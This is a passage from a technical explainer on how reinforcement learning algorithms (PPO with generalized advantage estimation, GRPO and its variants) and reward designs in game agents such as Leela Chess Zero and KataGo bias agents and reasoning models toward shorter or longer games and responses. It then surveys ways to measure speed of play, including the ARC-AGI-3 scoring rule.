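The exact gradient therefore favours the short route only when that route wins more often. An agent can also learn to prefer the short route if its training algorithm departs from the exact gradient.

### Short wins turn up first

An untrained agent plays almost at random, so it is likely to find short wins more often than long ones. Suppose it has four moves to choose from at every step, and any wrong move loses. It will find a given 3-move win about once in 4³ = 64 games, and a given 6-move win about once in 4⁶ = 4,096. If the two wins start with different moves, training will raise the probability of the short win's first move about 64 times as often as that of the long win's.

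This is an extreme case of the hazard from the agent's own mistakes, and it shrinks in the same way as the agent improves. Once the agent plays each later move correctly 99% of the time, the first move leads to a win 98% of the time on the 3-move route and 95% of the time on the 6-move route.

The agent may still keep its early preference for the short route. When both routes always win, the average update is zero, so the exact gradient does not move the policy back towards an even choice. The softmax agents in Shah and Gurney's grid experiment, by contrast, did move back. Many policy-gradient programs also add a small bonus for varied play, which would gradually return the policy towards an even choice.

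The wins an agent finds early in training can be long, because there may be far more ways to win slowly. If the agent picks randomly among four moves at each step, 64 different 6-move wins are together as likely as a single 3-move win. If there are 200 such 6-move wins, random play finds one of them in 4.9% of games and the 3-move win in 1.6%. If all 200 start with the same move, early training strengthens that move more than the first move of the short win.

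The clearest exception is games in which weak players can wander, as TD-Gammon did at first. On the ten-rung ladder from the previous section, a random agent starting from the ground climbs straight up only once in 1,024 attempts, so nearly all of its early successes are long. If the agent can keep trying forever, every game ends in success. Every result then equals the average, so training with that average as the baseline does not favour the direct climb.

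### How λ reduces the credit for early moves

The formula above gives every move in a game the same final result. In practice, PPO usually relies on a second network that estimates the value, V, of each position, and it combines those estimates with the result. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation. It starts from the surprise at each step, which, without discounting, is

reward + V(next position) − V(current position).

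A move's advantage is the surprise at that step, plus λ times the next surprise, plus λ² times the one after that, and so on, where λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final result minus V(current position). A lower λ gives less weight to later surprises, which reduces noise but makes the advantage depend more on the accuracy of V.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can create a preference about length. It studies language models that write out their reasoning before answering, so tokens take the place of moves. The model is rewarded only at the last token, γ is 1, and the algorithm averages the loss over each response's tokens.

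Let R be the surprise at the last step, and suppose the other surprises are no larger than a small number ε. For λ below 1 and a long response of T tokens, the theorem gives an average loss of about −R/(T(1 − λ)), up to a constant factor and an error of at most about ε/(1 − λ). Training is meant to lower the loss, which is lower for shorter responses when R is positive, as after a correct answer, and for longer responses when R is negative. At λ = 1, the main term no longer depends on T, but the possible error grows in proportion to T.

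Applied to a won game, the same arithmetic gives the following credit at λ = 0.95, counting only the final surprise.

| Agent's moves in the won game | Credit for the first move | Average credit per move | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90R | 0.95R | 2.9R |
| 9 | 0.66R | 0.82R | 7.4R |
| 20 | 0.38R | 0.64R | 12.8R |
| 100 | 0.006R | 0.20R | 19.9R |

The average credit per move falls as games get longer because the final surprise adds little credit to moves far from the end. The total credit rises because more moves receive some, but it can never exceed 20R.

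The theorem is weaker for long games than the table suggests. If V changes by up to 0.01 per step, the error term can be as large as 0.2, the same as the average credit for a 100-move win with R = 1. The error term would only get that large if nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Training follows the gradient of the loss, so a lower loss also isn't quite the same as a preference. But dividing by T shrinks the gradient too, so each move in a long win is reinforced less.

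When the value network is untrained and estimates every position at 0, λ works exactly like a discount factor. A move k steps before the final one receives 0.95^k of the final result, so the agent learns to prefer fast wins and slow losses, just as it would at γ = 0.95. Like the backward spread of value, this effect is strongest early in training and weakens as the network learns. If the network already values the position before the winning move at 0.95, R is only 0.05. With perfectly accurate values, λ doesn't affect the average update, because the surprise at each move already measures how much that move changed the chance of winning.

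A poor starting point for V can shorten responses more drastically. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces a collapse in response length to a value network initialized from a reward model. The reward model had learned to score only finished responses. As a value network, it made the advantages of earlier tokens too high, and the language model drifted towards short responses, although the reward itself probably didn't favour any particular length. The paper fixes this by training the value network on responses from a fixed policy, with λ = 1, before training the policy. *VAPO* (2025) does the same and also keeps λ at 1 for the value network's updates, even when the policy's λ is lower. A game agent whose value network starts from scratch wouldn't have this particular error.

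### Batches that pool many games

PPO's original formula does not average within each response, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source programs for training language models with PPO and found that all five did. Programs for training game agents more often gather a fixed number of steps from many games, as in the Generals.io training, and average over all those steps.

In a pooled batch, every step has the same weight, regardless of how long its game lasted. The theorem's comparison between 0.64R for a 20-move win and 0.20R for a 100-move win then no longer applies. The 100-move win has more total influence, with 19.9R compared to 12.8R for the 20-move win.

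But the agent chooses between a fast and a slow route at a particular move, and pooling doesn't change the credit for that move. If the routes separate at the first move, that move still gets 0.38R in a 20-move win and 0.006R in a 100-move win. So the theorem doesn't apply to pooled batches as stated, but λ can still favour short wins in them while the value estimates are poor.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the pooled case for GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value network. GRPO generates a group of responses to the same question. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't use λ.

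Han and colleagues count the upward pushes on tokens that continue a response and subtract those on the token that ends it. With N responses and a standard deviation of σ, the net push towards longer responses is

N × σ × (average length of correct responses − average length of incorrect responses).

Pooled GRPO therefore has no built-in length bias, but it amplifies any relation between length and success that already exists in the model's responses. It shortens all responses when the correct ones are shorter and lengthens them when the correct ones are longer.

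In self-play, however, the same count gives a net push close to zero when both players' moves go into the batch. Every decisive game then contributes one win and one loss of almost the same length, so the average lengths of wins and losses are nearly equal. The net push can be larger against a fixed opponent, because the agent's wins may be much shorter or longer than its losses. The comparison is loose in either case, since a game player has no move that simply ends the game.

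### The dispute over dividing by length

The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. Each token in a correct response then gets an upward push of 0.0087 if the response has 200 tokens, but 0.0017 if it has 1,000. For incorrect responses, the downward push per token is 0.0029 at 200 tokens and 0.0006 at 1,000.

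Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length creates a bias towards short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the incorrect ones. They propose Dr. GRPO, a version that removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

Each token's share of the weight shrinks as a response gets longer. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, but this only keeps the response's total weight the same. They also prove that when a short and a long correct response have the same advantage, the first tokens of the short one generally get the stronger update. The length ratio in that theorem comes from the division that Liu and colleagues criticise.

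The two groups therefore agree on the direction of the effect in GRPO but disagree about why it happens and what to do about it. Liu and colleagues want to remove the effect because it departs from the exact gradient. Fatemi and colleagues want shorter reasoning and recommend PPO with λ below 1 as a more reliable way to get it.

Fatemi and colleagues also base an argument on the token that ends a response. Raising that token's probability lowers the loss after a correct response, and reducing it lowers the loss after an incorrect one. Their proof holds the earlier tokens fixed, but a correct response of 100 tokens also reinforces the 99 tokens that continued the response. Han and colleagues therefore count both the ending token and the continuing ones.

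Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, their version of GRPO, on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses substantially shorter on test problems. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

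*R²PO* (2026) found a slight change in the same direction in a smaller comparison, using only 100 test questions. Under GRPO, the average length of incorrect responses grew from 281 tokens to 295, while that of correct responses stayed at 212. Both experiments support the prediction about long failures better than the prediction about short successes.

### Solvable and unsolvable problems

Fatemi and colleagues first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned the same reward, −0.5. Under PPO, responses grew longer as the loss fell, which fits the theorem's prediction for failures. The equivalent in a game would be an agent that loses every time and learns to take more moves to lose.

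They then used three sets of four competition problems that the model could sometimes solve, with initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets.

The largest reductions came from PPO training on eight maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format, −0.5 for an incorrect one and −1 for no answer in that format.

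| Model and test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, average of four tests | 6,848 → 3,119 | 57.0% → 58.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, average of four tests | 5,249 → 3,149 | 71.6% → 72.1% |

The small model's accuracy fell slightly on all three maths tests, and its average rose only because of a large gain on a multiple-choice science test. Fatemi and colleagues also picked the stage of training at which responses were shortest while accuracy remained reasonable, so the figures are closer to the method's best results than to its typical ones.

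These results fit the theorem but don't show that λ is the cause. Before this training, the small model's correct responses on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519. Shorter responses were already more likely to be correct, so training could have shortened responses even without a λ effect. A response cut off by a token cap would also have earned −1, so a cap may have added pressure toward shorter responses, as it seems to have done for the small search agents. A direct test would be to train the same model at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 and compare the length of correct responses at equal accuracy.

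GRPO stops favoring short wins once every response in a group succeeds, because all the rewards then equal the average and every advantage is 0. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated eight responses to each problem in two common training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other had both correct and incorrect responses. The other problems provided no training signal for GRPO. Likewise, a game agent that wins every game in a group learns nothing from that group, even if some of the wins were slow.

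### Collapse to very short responses

Response length can change even when all advantages are zero. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, the responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every response failed, so only a penalty for moving away from the original model influenced training. Fatemi and colleagues think shorter responses probably incurred less of this penalty. If so, it acted as a penalty on each token, and the shortening had nothing to do with success.

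Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, used GRPO and a related method, GSPO, to train a model on questions about images, changing only the loss function. Response length grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO.

GRPO and GSPO both divide by response length, and both use clipping to stop an update from changing probabilities too far. GSPO clips whole responses, while GRPO clips single tokens. According to the paper, GSPO clipped more incorrect responses than correct ones. The correct responses then dominated the updates, and dividing by length gave the short ones the largest update per token.

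Multiplying each response's loss by its length cancels the division. This prevented the collapse in the image model, and two text models trained this way gave longer responses than under GSPO, averaging 3,940 tokens rather than 2,611 in one model and 11,014 rather than 6,757 in the other. Accuracy on a maths competition also rose by 2.9 and 6.9 percentage points. All the runs had the same small penalty for responses close to the token limit, so that penalty alone can't explain the difference.

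The choice of training problems also affected response length. When the team added a set of harder maths problems, responses under GSPO grew longer instead of collapsing. The loss still favoured short successes, but longer reasoning apparently earned enough extra reward on the harder problems to outweigh that bias.

Chance can also greatly affect response length. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) repeated GRPO training on one model with five random orderings of the data. Average response length ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens, with a limit of 10,240. The paper's new method, which gives different tokens different credit, produced averages between 2,812 and 4,066. Its accuracy gains were largest over the two GRPO runs with the shortest responses, so part of its benefit may have come from avoiding very short responses.

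These collapses have no exact counterpart in board games. A language model can end its response at any token, but a player has to reach a position where the rules end the game. Unless the agent can resign, training can't shorten its games just by making it more likely to stop.

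## Building in a preference for short games

A designer who wants quick wins can reward speed in training or add a bonus for speed to the search. Both methods penalize extra moves, and if the penalty is too large, the agent gives up wins to keep games short.

### Two kings on a small board

Schmidt and colleagues compared four rewards on their two-king endgame, again on the 3 × 9 board. Each king can start on any of the three squares in its back row, which gives nine starting positions. With perfect play, the first player wins from six and the second player from the other three. A game is a draw if nobody has won after 180 ply, which is far more than good players need.

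All the agents learned by AlphaZero's method, with a small network and 180 simulations per move. After every 25 games of self-play, the network trained on the latest 125 games and then played an 18-game match against a perfect player, with two games from each starting position. A win in T ply scored 1 − T/180, a loss in T ply scored the negative of that, and a draw scored 0. A perfect agent would total 0, because its opponent would win the same positions equally fast. Schmidt and colleagues counted each point below 0 as a demerit, so the maximum would be 18 demerits, for losing every game instantly.

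Agents trained on the usual result-only reward were slow to stop making moves that ran out the clock against the perfect player. They still had not reached 0 demerits at the end of training, because they didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions. Their reward gave them no reason to do so.

The slack moves did more harm here than in Hex, where no game can go on forever. Training may have hidden the problem, because the agents picked moves partly at random in self-play, so one that kept postponing a win would eventually win by chance. In the test matches they always played their top choice, so they could keep postponing a win until the 180-ply limit.

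The hand-tuned reward used the same formula as the match score, so each extra ply lowered the winner's reward by 1/180 and raised the loser's by the same amount. Agents trained on it quickly learned perfect play. The comparison favours them, though, because they trained on the measure that the researchers later used to judge them.

### Ranking a game against recent ones

For the other two rewards, the designer only has to rank the possible outcomes, not decide how much a move is worth. The ranking runs from the fastest win through slower wins, draws and slow losses to the fastest loss. The reward then comes from the agent's own recent games, in four steps.

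1. The program keeps the outcomes of the latest 125 self-play games.
2. When a new game ends, it finds the fraction f of those games that had a worse outcome for the same side.
3. That side receives 2f − 1, and the opponent receives the negative.
4. New games replace old ones, so the reward for a given outcome changes as the agent improves.

A 20-ply win earns a high reward when most recent wins took 40 ply, but a low one once most take 15. At the start there are no games to compare with, so all outcomes earn the same reward and play is random. The agent with this reward therefore started slowly, but then improved quickly.

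Schmidt and colleagues' network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, the number of ply left if the game is won, and the number left if it is lost. For example, it might give a 60% chance of a win in 11 ply, a 35% chance of a loss in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw. The program looks up the current reward for each of these outcomes and averages them, weighted by probability. If the network predicted the reward directly, it would soon be out of date, because the ranking keeps changing.

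Ranking can give a slow win a negative reward. Suppose the first player won 65 of the last 100 games and lost 35. A slow win that outranks all the losses but only five of the other wins ranks below the median, so its reward is negative. The agent might then risk a loss to get a faster win.

The fourth reward reduces this problem. Schmidt and colleagues treat each game as half of a two-game match in which the players swap sides, and pair it with every other recent game. A player who wins both games gets a full point. If each player wins one, the faster winner gets only α points, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this reward is the same as the plain ranking, and at α = 0 speed doesn't count. The experiment used α = 0.5.

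The table applies the four rewards to an example in which the agent can either take a certain win in 25 ply or gamble on a win in 11 ply, with a loss in 15 ply if the gamble fails. The 25-ply win ranks above 40 of the other 99 games, the 11-ply win above 90, and the loss above 15.

| Reward | Win in 25 ply | Win in 11 ply | Loss in 15 ply | Chance of success that justifies the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
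| Result only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Hand-tuned | 0.86 | 0.94 | −0.92 | 96% |
| Rank | −0.19 | 0.82 | −0.70 | 33% |
| Rank with winning bonus | 0.08 | 0.58 | −0.67 | 60% |

Under the plain ranking, the agent would give up a certain win for a gamble that loses two times out of three. The opposition game (the researchers' name for the two-king endgame) doesn't expose this weakness, because an agent that has mastered it can identify which fast wins are certain and never has to gamble. The weakness could be serious in a larger game, where the agent can only estimate its chances.

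The agent with the winning bonus learned faster at first than the one with the plain ranking, but then took some time to get past a plateau. Schmidt and colleagues say that at a plateau near 5 demerits, the agent keeps making theoretically winning moves that delay the end, until the game times out. The agent has the winning side in nine of the 18 games, and each timeout adds slightly less than one demerit, so five demerits mean that it timed out in five or six of the nine games it should have won. Halving the value of speed may have made the plateau harder to leave, though a single small game can't establish that.

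### Moves left in Leela Chess Zero

Users of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's method, knew it for aimless play in won endgames. A contributor to the forum thread *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020) wrote that its endgame results were already quite good but the games were "just ugly". Suggested remedies included handing the endgame over to a conventional engine, adding a small bonus for material and pawn moves, and adding a network output called the moves-left head.

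Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced this output, which predicts how much longer the game will last, measured in ply (Haque, 2021). The network learns to make this prediction from finished training games, where the number of ply remaining is known for every position. The prediction therefore estimates how long similar games usually last, including wasted moves, and can be far from the length of the fastest win. The developers hoped that using it in the search would lead to shorter routes and less "shuffling", and that doing the same in training games would teach the network to avoid shuffling even without help from the search.

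Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes how the prediction enters the search. The program estimates how many moves a candidate move would add to or remove from the game, multiplies that number by a slope, and caps the result at 0.03. It then multiplies the result by 1.65 × |Q| − 0.65 × Q², where Q is again the average value from the search, and adds it to the move's score. This factor is 1 when the win is certain. The bonus favours shorter games when the program is winning and longer ones when it is losing, but it applies only when Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80.

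A bonus of 0.03 can influence a program that searches thousands of positions per move. In the earlier tree-search example, the immediate win needed a lead of about 0.1, but that search had only 64 simulations. The required lead is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so it falls to 0.03 after about 700 and 0.008 after 10,000. By the same calculation, a long search would also make better use of the small advantage that a discount factor gives to a faster win.

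The threshold matters because a short game helps only the side that wins it. In a level position, the lines with the fewest moves left may be quick draws or sharp attacks that either side could win, and a bonus for shortness would steer the program towards them for no good reason. Once one side is clearly winning, most of the likely continuations end in the same result, and the predicted length mainly shows how long that result will take.

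Leela's developers changed the default threshold several times. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.26.0 (2020) had a default of 1.0, which turned the effect off. The default later became 0, and in version 0.30.0 the developers raised it to 0.8 and made the effect increase gradually above the threshold. The same version added "contempt", which adjusts the predicted chances for an assumed difference in strength between the players. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) advises a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 with extreme contempt settings, probably because contempt can make a position look nearly won when it isn't.

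Even above the threshold, the bonus can favor a faster move that is less likely to win. A value of 0.8 can mean a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, so the program can still lose. A bonus of 0.03 can outweigh a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of winning if those wins become losses, or 3 points if they become draws. In the final of a computer chess championship, Leela Chess Zero used a maximum bonus of 0.1, which raises these figures to 5 and 10 points. Its slope was 0.0088, so a move reached the maximum by shortening the predicted game by about 11 ply.

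The overall effect on strength appears to be small. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length* (2021), Richardson says that the moves-left head doesn't seem to make the program stronger but tends to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. This is one user's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the idea that a strong agent rewarded only for winning loses little by taking longer than necessary, so shortening its games improves how they look more than the results.

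Leela can also play faster without risking any wins when only a few pieces remain, because endgame tablebases list the correct result of every such position. An optional setting limits the program to the winning moves that lead soonest to a capture or pawn move. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, this speeds up play but doesn't always give the shortest win. The setting does rule out fast moves that only seem to win, which a bonus based on estimates can't do.

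### Points in Go

In Go, the winner's margin is a natural second goal. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the program KataGo, which adds a reward for points to the usual ±1 for the result. Wu wanted to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games. If x is the final difference in score, the total is

sign(x) + c × f((x − x₀)/b),

where b is the width of the board and f is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The constant c, which sets the importance of the score, started at 0.5 and fell to 0.4 after two days of the main training run. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score it currently expects, so the curve is steepest around that score.

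An agent that expects to win by 20 points therefore still gains from winning by 22, so a slack move that gives up two points leaves it worse off. The curve flattens at both ends, so a small chance of an enormous win adds little. At c = 0.4, a certain win by the expected margin is worth 1, no win can be worth more than 1.4, and a loss is worth −1 or less. KataGo would therefore never accept more than a one-in-six risk of losing in exchange for a bigger win, and would accept that much only for a huge margin.

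Schmidt and colleagues call KataGo's curve ad hoc and hand-tuned, but say it works well in practice. They also describe SAI, another Go program, which gives the losing side imaginary bonus points. If SAI leads by 10 points and the opponent gets a 9-point bonus, the game looks close again and every point matters. If the bonus is 12 points, SAI seems to be behind and might take risks in a game it has already won.

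Neither method rewards speed, and an agent that maximizes points may even play longer than one that maximizes only its chance of winning. But both methods show that a win-only agent can play won positions more precisely once the reward or the search distinguishes between wins.

### Short simulations in tree search

Older forms of Monte Carlo tree search have no neural network to judge a position, so the program plays each simulated game to the end with random or very simple moves and records who won. *Quality-based Rewards for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Simulations* (Pepels, Tak and colleagues, 2014) proposed counting short simulated wins for more than long ones. Each of these moves adds uncertainty to the result, so a short simulation is better evidence of who is winning. The proposal was not intended to make real games shorter.

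Their Relative Bonus compares the length of a simulation, d, with the average for simulations won by the same player. It divides the difference by the standard deviation to get

λ = (average length − d) / standard deviation.

This λ is unrelated to the λ in PPO. An S-shaped curve turns it into a number b between −1 and 1, and a constant k sets the curve's steepness. A simulated win counts as 1 + a × b and a loss as −(1 + a × b), where a is the size of the bonus. Draws stay at 0.

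Suppose simulations average 60 moves with a standard deviation of 10, and take k = 1 and a = 0.25. A 50-move win then counts as 1.12 and a 70-move win as 0.88. If a move wins 60% of its simulations in 70 moves and loses the others in 60, its average is 0.13. Another move that wins only 55%, but in 50 moves, averages 0.16. The search prefers the second move even though it wins less often, which is a good choice only if the short simulations are more reliable.

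Pepels and colleagues warn that the estimated average can bias the search towards shorter games. They therefore reset the average and standard deviation after every real move and leave the first 5% of simulations unchanged while the program collects new figures. They report that this bonus and a similar one for the quality of the final position improved play in six two-player games.

The right strength for the bonus varies widely between games. In *Comparison of Monte Carlo Tree Search Variants*, Guba and Gemrot tuned the Relative Bonus separately for three games before comparing it with other methods, and chose k = 10 for chess, 0.5 for combat in a space strategy game and 100 for combat in a real-time strategy game. At k = 100 the curve is almost a step, so nearly any simulation shorter than average gets the full bonus.

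### Rewarding the shorter of two successes

A language-model agent often attempts the same task several times during training, so the lengths of its attempts can be compared more directly. *SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for each successful attempt that depends on how many steps it took relative to the other successful attempts. Failed attempts get no bonus, so an agent can't gain by failing quickly, as it can when the objective is average reward. The rest of the method trains the agent to find its own mistakes and learn from corrections at the steps where it made them.

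For two successful attempts that took T₁ and T₂ steps, the shorter-is-better score of the first is

1 / (1 + (T₁/T₂)^(1/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the score reacts to a difference in length. At the paper's setting of τ = 0.1, the exponent is 10. A 10-step success scores 0.86 against a 12-step one and 0.999 against a 20-step one. Each attempt's bonus is its average score against the other successes, multiplied by 5. Only proportions matter, so 10 steps against 12 counts the same as 100 against 120, and the designer doesn't have to choose a target length.

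The bonus also changes what the agent learns from tasks it has mastered. SCOPE uses GRPO, under which the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. With the length bonus, three successes in 10, 12 and 20 steps receive average scores of 0.93, 0.57 and 0.003, which GRPO converts to advantages of about 1.1, 0.2 and −1.3. Training therefore makes the moves of the 20-step success less likely, almost as if it had failed. A smaller bonus wouldn't help when every attempt in the group succeeds, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. If the slower method was more reliable, the agent could succeed less often after abandoning it.

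In the published tests, agents trained with the length bonus succeeded more often. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulator and tested it on 128 of them. The full method succeeded on 98.4%, compared with 93.0% without the length bonus. Replacing the relative bonus with one based on absolute length gave 97.7%, one task fewer, so the test is weak evidence about which kind of bonus is better.

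A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 7.7 steps per task after training with SCOPE and 22.0 after ordinary GRPO. That saving comes from the whole method, not just the length bonus. SCOPE also raised the success rate from 85.2% to 99.2%, and an agent that fails less often spends fewer steps on failed attempts. After the early part of training, the smaller model's attempts were generally shorter with the length bonus than without it, which is better evidence that the bonus itself saved steps.

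A stronger preference for short attempts lowered the success rate. When Liu and colleagues halved τ to 0.05, which makes the score more sensitive to small differences in length, success on the household tasks fell from 98.4% to 93.8%, close to the result with no length bonus. Doubling τ to 0.2 also lowered success, to 96.1%.

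## How to measure speed of play

The average number of moves per win, the most obvious measure of speed, can make the better of two agents look slower. Suppose agents A and B each play one game from each of the same 100 starting positions. A wins from 60 positions in 20 moves each. B wins from the same 60, also in 20 moves each, and from another 30 harder positions in 50 moves each. A's average is 20 moves per win and B's is (60 × 20 + 30 × 50)/90 = 30, although B is as fast as A in every position that A wins.

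The average is misleading because it covers a different set of games for each agent. B's extra wins come from positions that A can't win, and they raise B's average. The same thing can happen to a single agent during training. Its average win gets longer as it learns to win harder positions, and it seems to speed up if it forgets how to win them.

### Counting every game

One remedy is to compare the agents only on positions that both of them win. A and B then tie at 20 moves. If the agents choose their moves partly at random, they need to play each position several times so that one lucky win can't decide whether a position is included. This comparison also ignores the other 40 positions, which account for all of B's advantage.

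A curve of the share of games won by move n shows both how often and how quickly an agent wins. Agents A and B have each won 60% of their games by move 20, but by move 50, A is still at 60% and B has reached 90%. Each percentage is out of all 100 games the agent played, so losses, draws and unfinished games lower the curve.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the usual method for waiting times, can overestimate how often an agent wins if the tester enters losses as dropouts. It assumes that cases which drop out early would have gone on like those that stayed. That is reasonable for a patient who moves away during a medical trial, but a lost game can never become a win. If A's 40 failures are all losses on move 10 and the tester enters them as dropouts, the estimate is that A wins 100% of its games by move 20. A game that the tester stops at move 100 is different because the agent might have won it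 later, so the curve should end at that move.

To get a single number from the curve, the tester can set a cap on moves and average the game lengths, counting any game the agent hasn't won by the cap as lasting that long. With a cap of 100 moves, A averages 52 and B averages 37. With a cap of 50, both average 32, because B's extra wins come right at the cap and so count the same as games it hasn't won. The average therefore means little unless the cap is reported with it.

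Wins per move played also uses every game, but it depends on how long failed games last. If each failed game lasts 50 moves, A wins 0.019 games per move and B wins 0.028. If each lasts 10 moves, A wins 0.038 and B wins 0.032, because A loses quickly and starts the next game sooner. The two agents tie when failed games last 18 moves. This measure is the average-reward objective with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so it suits repeated tasks.

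### Distance from perfect play

All these figures depend on the opponent and on the choice of starting positions. In a solved game, or an endgame with complete tables, the tester can also ask how many moves the agent wasted. Suppose that a position is a win in D ply if the winner takes the fastest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. The length of the actual game is then

T = D + ply wasted by the winner − ply given away by the loser.

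For example, suppose an agent starts from a position that perfect play wins in 11 ply. Its slack moves add 4 ply, and its opponent's mistakes remove 6. The game lasts 9 ply, which is shorter than perfect play even though the agent wasted moves. The tester should therefore add up the ply wasted by each of the agent's moves, or use an opponent that always chooses the longest defence. Either method measures how much longer the agent takes to win than perfect play would.

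Excess moves can be counted only in games the agent wins, so which games it wins can distort their average too. Researchers in robot navigation use a measure called success weighted by path length, which includes failures. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, capped at 1. If the fastest forced win in the example takes 10 moves from each of the 60 easier positions and 40 from each of the 30 harder ones, A averages 0.30 and B averages 0.54.

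This score combines two faults, winning slowly and losing. An agent that always wins but takes twice as long as necessary gets 0.5, and so does one that wins half its games by the fastest route and loses the rest. It is best to report the win rate alongside the score.

The share of available immediate wins that an agent takes can be measured without tables, because a program can check whether any legal move wins at once. Lovering and colleagues' Hex position with a winning move and a bridge is a test of this kind. The share should be compared with that of an agent indifferent to speed. If ten moves keep the win and one of them wins immediately, such an agent takes the immediate win about 10% of the time. An agent that takes it 30% of the time has some preference for speed, even though it usually plays something slower. The measure covers only the last move of the game, so an agent could always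 finish when the chance arises and still waste 30 moves getting there.

### Keeping a win without making progress

Accuracy against an endgame table may not measure how quickly an agent wins. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on all non-trivial chess endgames with three or four pieces. The study used tables that record the number of ply to checkmate, but it counted a move as a mistake only if the move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Any other move counted as correct, however much it delayed the win.

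The study compared a weak network from early in training with a strong one. Each network chose moves both directly and with a search of 400 simulations. The totals below are sums of the published counts for the six four-piece endgames, which contain about 20.6 million positions.

| | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without search | 2,061,880 (10%) | 47,581 (0.23%) |
| Mistakes with 400 simulations | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.003%) |

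The strong network with search made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames, which include king and rook against king. A program could get a perfect score in that endgame by shuffling its rook between safe squares forever, because every such move keeps the win. Haque and colleagues tested each position separately instead of playing games to the end. They left two related questions for future work: how often the program keeps a win while moving further from checkmate, and how often it would run into the fifty-move rule. One could answer both from the same tables, since they already contain the distance to mate after every move.

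The study suggests that a win is less safe when it is further away. In queen against rook endgames, the strong network with search made mistakes only at the higher depths, where the table's result was many ply away. Closer to the end, search corrected all of the network's errors. A slow move that leaves the win far away may therefore keep the program in positions where it still makes mistakes, although the error rate did not rise steadily with depth.

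A program can mistake a draw for a win. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew, but the network valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the winning ones at 0.85 and 0.39. The search chose a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. A tester who looked only at the program's own values would have classed the drawing move as the best way to win. Outside solved positions, testers have no table to check against, so a count of "slack moves" based on an engine's estimates will include some real mistakes.

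### Action counts against people

Most games have no solver, and human play can then serve as the standard. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an agent's score for each level it completes is

(human baseline actions / agent's actions)².

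An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many scores 0.01. Later levels count for more, with the fifth level of a game having five times the weight of the first. The final score is the average over all games. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can save actions by thinking longer or by running its own simulation of the game.

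ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 1.15. An agent reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. Because the cap is above 1, fast levels can make up for slow ones. If an agent reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get 100% for the game. So a perfect score doesn't quite require human speed on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes it that way.

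At launch, the human baseline was the second-best player on each level, which made luck too important. On at least one level, players had to make a choice before they knew enough, and that choice could rule out the shortest route. The baseline is now the median first-time player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players when the number is even.

This median leaves out everyone who failed, so it has the same selection problem as moves per win. In one public game, only 2 of 12 people completed the final level, so the baseline would be the slower of those two. If failures counted as longer than any success, the median person would have no finishing time. The baseline for hard levels is therefore a demanding standard, because it describes unusually successful players.

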